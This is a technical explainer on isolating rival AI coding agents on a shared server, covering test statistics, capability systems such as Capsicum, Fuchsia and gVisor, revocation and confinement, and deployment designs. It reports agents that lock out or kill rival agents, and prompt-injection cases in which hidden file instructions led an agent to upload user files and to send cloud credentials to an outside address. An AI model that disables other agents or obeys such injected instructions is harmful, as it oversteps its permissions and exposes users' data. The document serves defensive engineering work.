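With four-hour runs, the last row would take about 500 days on one set of machines.

Only runs in which agents try to lock out a rival test the restrictions. If agents tried this in only 30 of the 120 runs, then by the same formula the restrictions might still fail in up to 9.5% of such runs.

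Even the 2.5% figure treats failure as a matter of chance. A permission check usually fails because an agent has found a route that nobody closed, so trying the same command a thousand times reveals little more than trying it once. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to act alike, so all 120 runs could miss a route that a different model would find immediately. The figure applies only to the model, prompts and task in the test.

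Twenty runs with each set-up would clearly show a large effect, such as lockouts falling from 60% of runs to none. A small loss of useful work is much harder to detect. Suppose all three rewrites pass their tests in about 80% of runs under two set-ups. With 120 runs each, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 10 percentage points, so a real loss of 5 points could go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 490 runs with each set-up.

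### What the restrictions cost

The table compares agents that have an account's full authority with agents that have separate accounts and individually granted rights. The figures come from different systems, so they indicate the size of each cost but don't predict the total for one server.

| | Full authority of the account | Individually granted rights |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | None between agents that share an account or `sudo` | Blocks direct kills and lockouts, but not persuasion |
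| Compatibility | Existing tools work unchanged | Some tools fail until someone changes them |
| Set-up work | Very little | Accounts, directories and services for each agent; with Capsicum, from 2 to 409 lines of code per program in published examples |
| Speed | No added delay | With Capsicum, about 0.06 microseconds per file operation and 1.5 milliseconds per new sandbox |
| Blocked legitimate work | Little, until a rival causes an outage | 11 of 42 tasks in a trial of PORTICO; 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points with AgentCap |
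| Dependence on a trusted supervisor | Low | High, because one fault can affect every agent |

#### Changing existing programs

Watson and colleagues measured the work of moving several programs to Capsicum. The network monitor `tcpdump` needed only two new lines of code, because it opens everything it needs at the start and then processes data in a loop. But with this change, the program could still read the user's key presses, which took a few more lines to prevent. It also could no longer look up the names of computers, because the code for this opened a file after the restrictions had begun, so the developers had to switch to a separate look-up service.

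Restricting the compression program `gzip` took 409 lines of code, about 16% of its source. At first, the restricted version ran faster than the original, which made the developers suspicious. They found a bug that the compiler had not caught. The user's chosen compression level wasn't reaching the sandbox, so the program was using the wrong setting.

Google's Chromium browser had millions of lines of code, but sandboxing it took only about 100 because its developers had already divided it into separate processes. By comparison, its sandbox code for Windows took 22,350 lines, and its three Linux sandboxes took between 200 and 11,301.

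Coding agents are probably closer to `gzip` than to `tcpdump`, because they may use dozens of tools, such as compilers and package managers, that open files by name throughout their work. This is a good reason to start with separate Linux accounts, which most tools already support.

#### Speed and interruptions

The delays are small compared with the seconds an agent may wait for each reply from its model. Capsicum added about 0.06 microseconds to simple operations on open files, and 2.4 milliseconds to each run of `gzip`, whatever the file's size. Starting a program through a process descriptor took about 6% longer than starting it the usual way. Watson and colleagues took these measurements in 2010 on a 1.86 GHz processor, so the absolute times should be shorter today.

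Restrictions can also save time by replacing approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that a sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84% by letting the agent work within set limits without asking.

#### Relying on new components

The supervisor, tool server and deployment service are new programs that can fail. In Anthropic's products, the established isolation tools proved dependable, but a network proxy that the company wrote itself failed. The proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product needed it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's files through the proxy to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carried the session's own token.

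Isolation caused other problems. An early version of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so users couldn't use it at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened in the virtual machine.

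For the three agents, the supervisor's code deserves more review time than the Linux kernel's account checks, which far more people have tested. The operator should also send the agents' logs somewhere staff can monitor them.

### Who uses capability systems now

FreeBSD has included Capsicum in its standard kernel since version 10, released in 2014, but each program must be modified to use it. Linux never adopted Capsicum, and most agent frameworks target Linux, macOS and Windows.

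An operator can't simply move a production server and its development tools to Fuchsia, which runs on a narrow range of consumer devices. 9to5Google's *Fuchsia version 16 rolling out to Nest Hub devices, here’s what’s new* (2024) reported that all three models of Google's Nest Hub smart display used it. 9to5Google also reported that Google dropped a plan to extend Fuchsia to smart speakers after laying off at least 16% of the team's roughly 400 members. Schoon's *Hey Google, where is the next Nest Hub?* (2026) reported that Google had still not released a new Nest Hub by October 2026. Fuchsia's development continues, and the project's release notes for version F31 are dated July 22, 2026.

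Companies that run many agents mostly put ordinary Linux programs inside stronger sandboxes. gVisor, one such sandbox, itself handles most of the requests a program makes to the operating system, so few reach the host's kernel. Anthropic uses it to run code for claude.ai. In November 2026, Google donated gVisor and Agent Substrate, a system for running large numbers of agents, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which maintains open-source software for data centres. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) explains that agents run untrusted code and need isolation from their host and its network.

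These sandboxes separate agents from each other, but they don't provide a right to stop one particular job. An operator who needs such rights has to add something like a tool server.

### Old objections to capabilities

Critics have long argued that nobody can revoke a capability, that capabilities spread without control and that they are too hard to manage. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller et al., 2003) answers the first two objections directly. It answers the third only indirectly, because the remaining "myth" it addresses is that capabilities and access control lists are equivalent.

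#### Revocation

Miller and colleagues accept that a holder keeps its capability, but reply that a caretaker, a forwarding object with an off switch, can still end the access. In a 2015 mailing-list exchange about their paper, Jerry Leichter objected that it "cheats a bit" because it answers critics by extending the capability model. Several systems have used this extension, but an operator has to check that a particular product includes it. The supervisor also has to set up the caretaker before it grants access. If the TypeScript agent already has a direct reference to a job, adding a caretaker later won't remove that reference.

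Revocation is harder when rights are signed tokens that several services check. In every token format that Zagidulin and Caballero surveyed, a service has to learn about a revocation from a source it can reach. One format, KYA-OS, treats a token as revoked if the service can't reach the revocation list. This is safer if the agent is dangerous, but a rival could disable the agent by blocking access to the list. Another format, UCAN, doesn't define what happens if the network fails.

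#### Confinement

The objection about uncontrolled spread goes back to an argument that Boebert published in 1984. Suppose Bob may read secret files but must not write to a public file, while Alice may write to the public file. The argument runs as follows:

1. Alice stores her capability to write to the public file in that same file.
2. Bob, who may read the file, retrieves the capability.
3. Bob uses it to copy secrets into the public file.

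Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if anything that carries data can also carry capabilities. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so Alice can write the bits of a capability into a file, but reading them gives no one access. Alice can pass Bob a real capability only if she has a capability to Bob. In such a system, the supervisor could let the Go and Rust agents read the same log without letting them exchange capabilities.

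The objection still applies to rights that consist of text, such as tokens, because they can spread wherever text can. Even if each token works only with its holder's private key, the holder can act for a rival. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, UCAN's own documentation states that UCAN doesn't offer confinement.

#### Management

Access control lists also take work to manage because someone has to keep the names in them up to date. Miller and colleagues complain that people rarely take this work into account. A capability system avoids it because each new program starts with its own set of rights.

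Capabilities create work for programmers, who have to split one program into several that exchange messages. Watson and colleagues call this the largest single problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. They also admit that Capsicum puts the security rules in each program's code, so a reviewer has no separate policy document to analyze. FreeBSD's `procstat` command can list the capabilities a running process has, but not those it might receive later.

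The management objection is therefore the strongest of the three in practice. An operator can reduce the work by granting individual rights only where agents must share something and using ordinary accounts and directories everywhere else.

### Choosing a design for a deployment

For one trusted agent on a developer's machine, a sandbox with access to one project directory is usually enough. The agent has no rivals, so separate rights over processes would add work but little protection. It still shouldn't have `sudo` access or be able to reach stored passwords or unapproved network addresses. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that told Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 repeats. It was following its user's instructions, so only limits on file and network access could reliably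 have prevented this.

Agents that cooperate on a project should each have their own account, working directory, and limits on memory and processes. They can share code through a repository that rejects forced pushes. These measures use standard Linux features and prevent most accidental damage. They are worth the effort even if the agents' tasks are compatible, because sharing a directory and a request limit was enough to make Mythos 5 agents kill each other. A tool server becomes useful if one agent needs to stop another's jobs. The operator can also divide risky work, as in *L3M*, where one agent can build a program that only another agent can run.

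Agents that serve different owners need the strongest separation. Each owner's agents should run in their own virtual machine, with their own credentials and budget, and no owner should have root on a machine that another depends on. Where owners have to share something, such as a database, a service that none of their agents can change should check every request to it. Each owner should be able to revoke only its own agents' rights. The host of the shared service needs the power to suspend any agent, and the owners should agree in advance on when it may do so.

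The Go, Rust and TypeScript agents have one operator, but their goals conflict as much as if they had different owners, so the operator should treat them that way. Each agent can develop its backend in a separate virtual machine and send finished builds to the deployment service. If the company can't afford the extra machines, separate accounts without `sudo`, separate process-ID namespaces and the tool server would still block the direct ways for one agent to disable another on the shared server.
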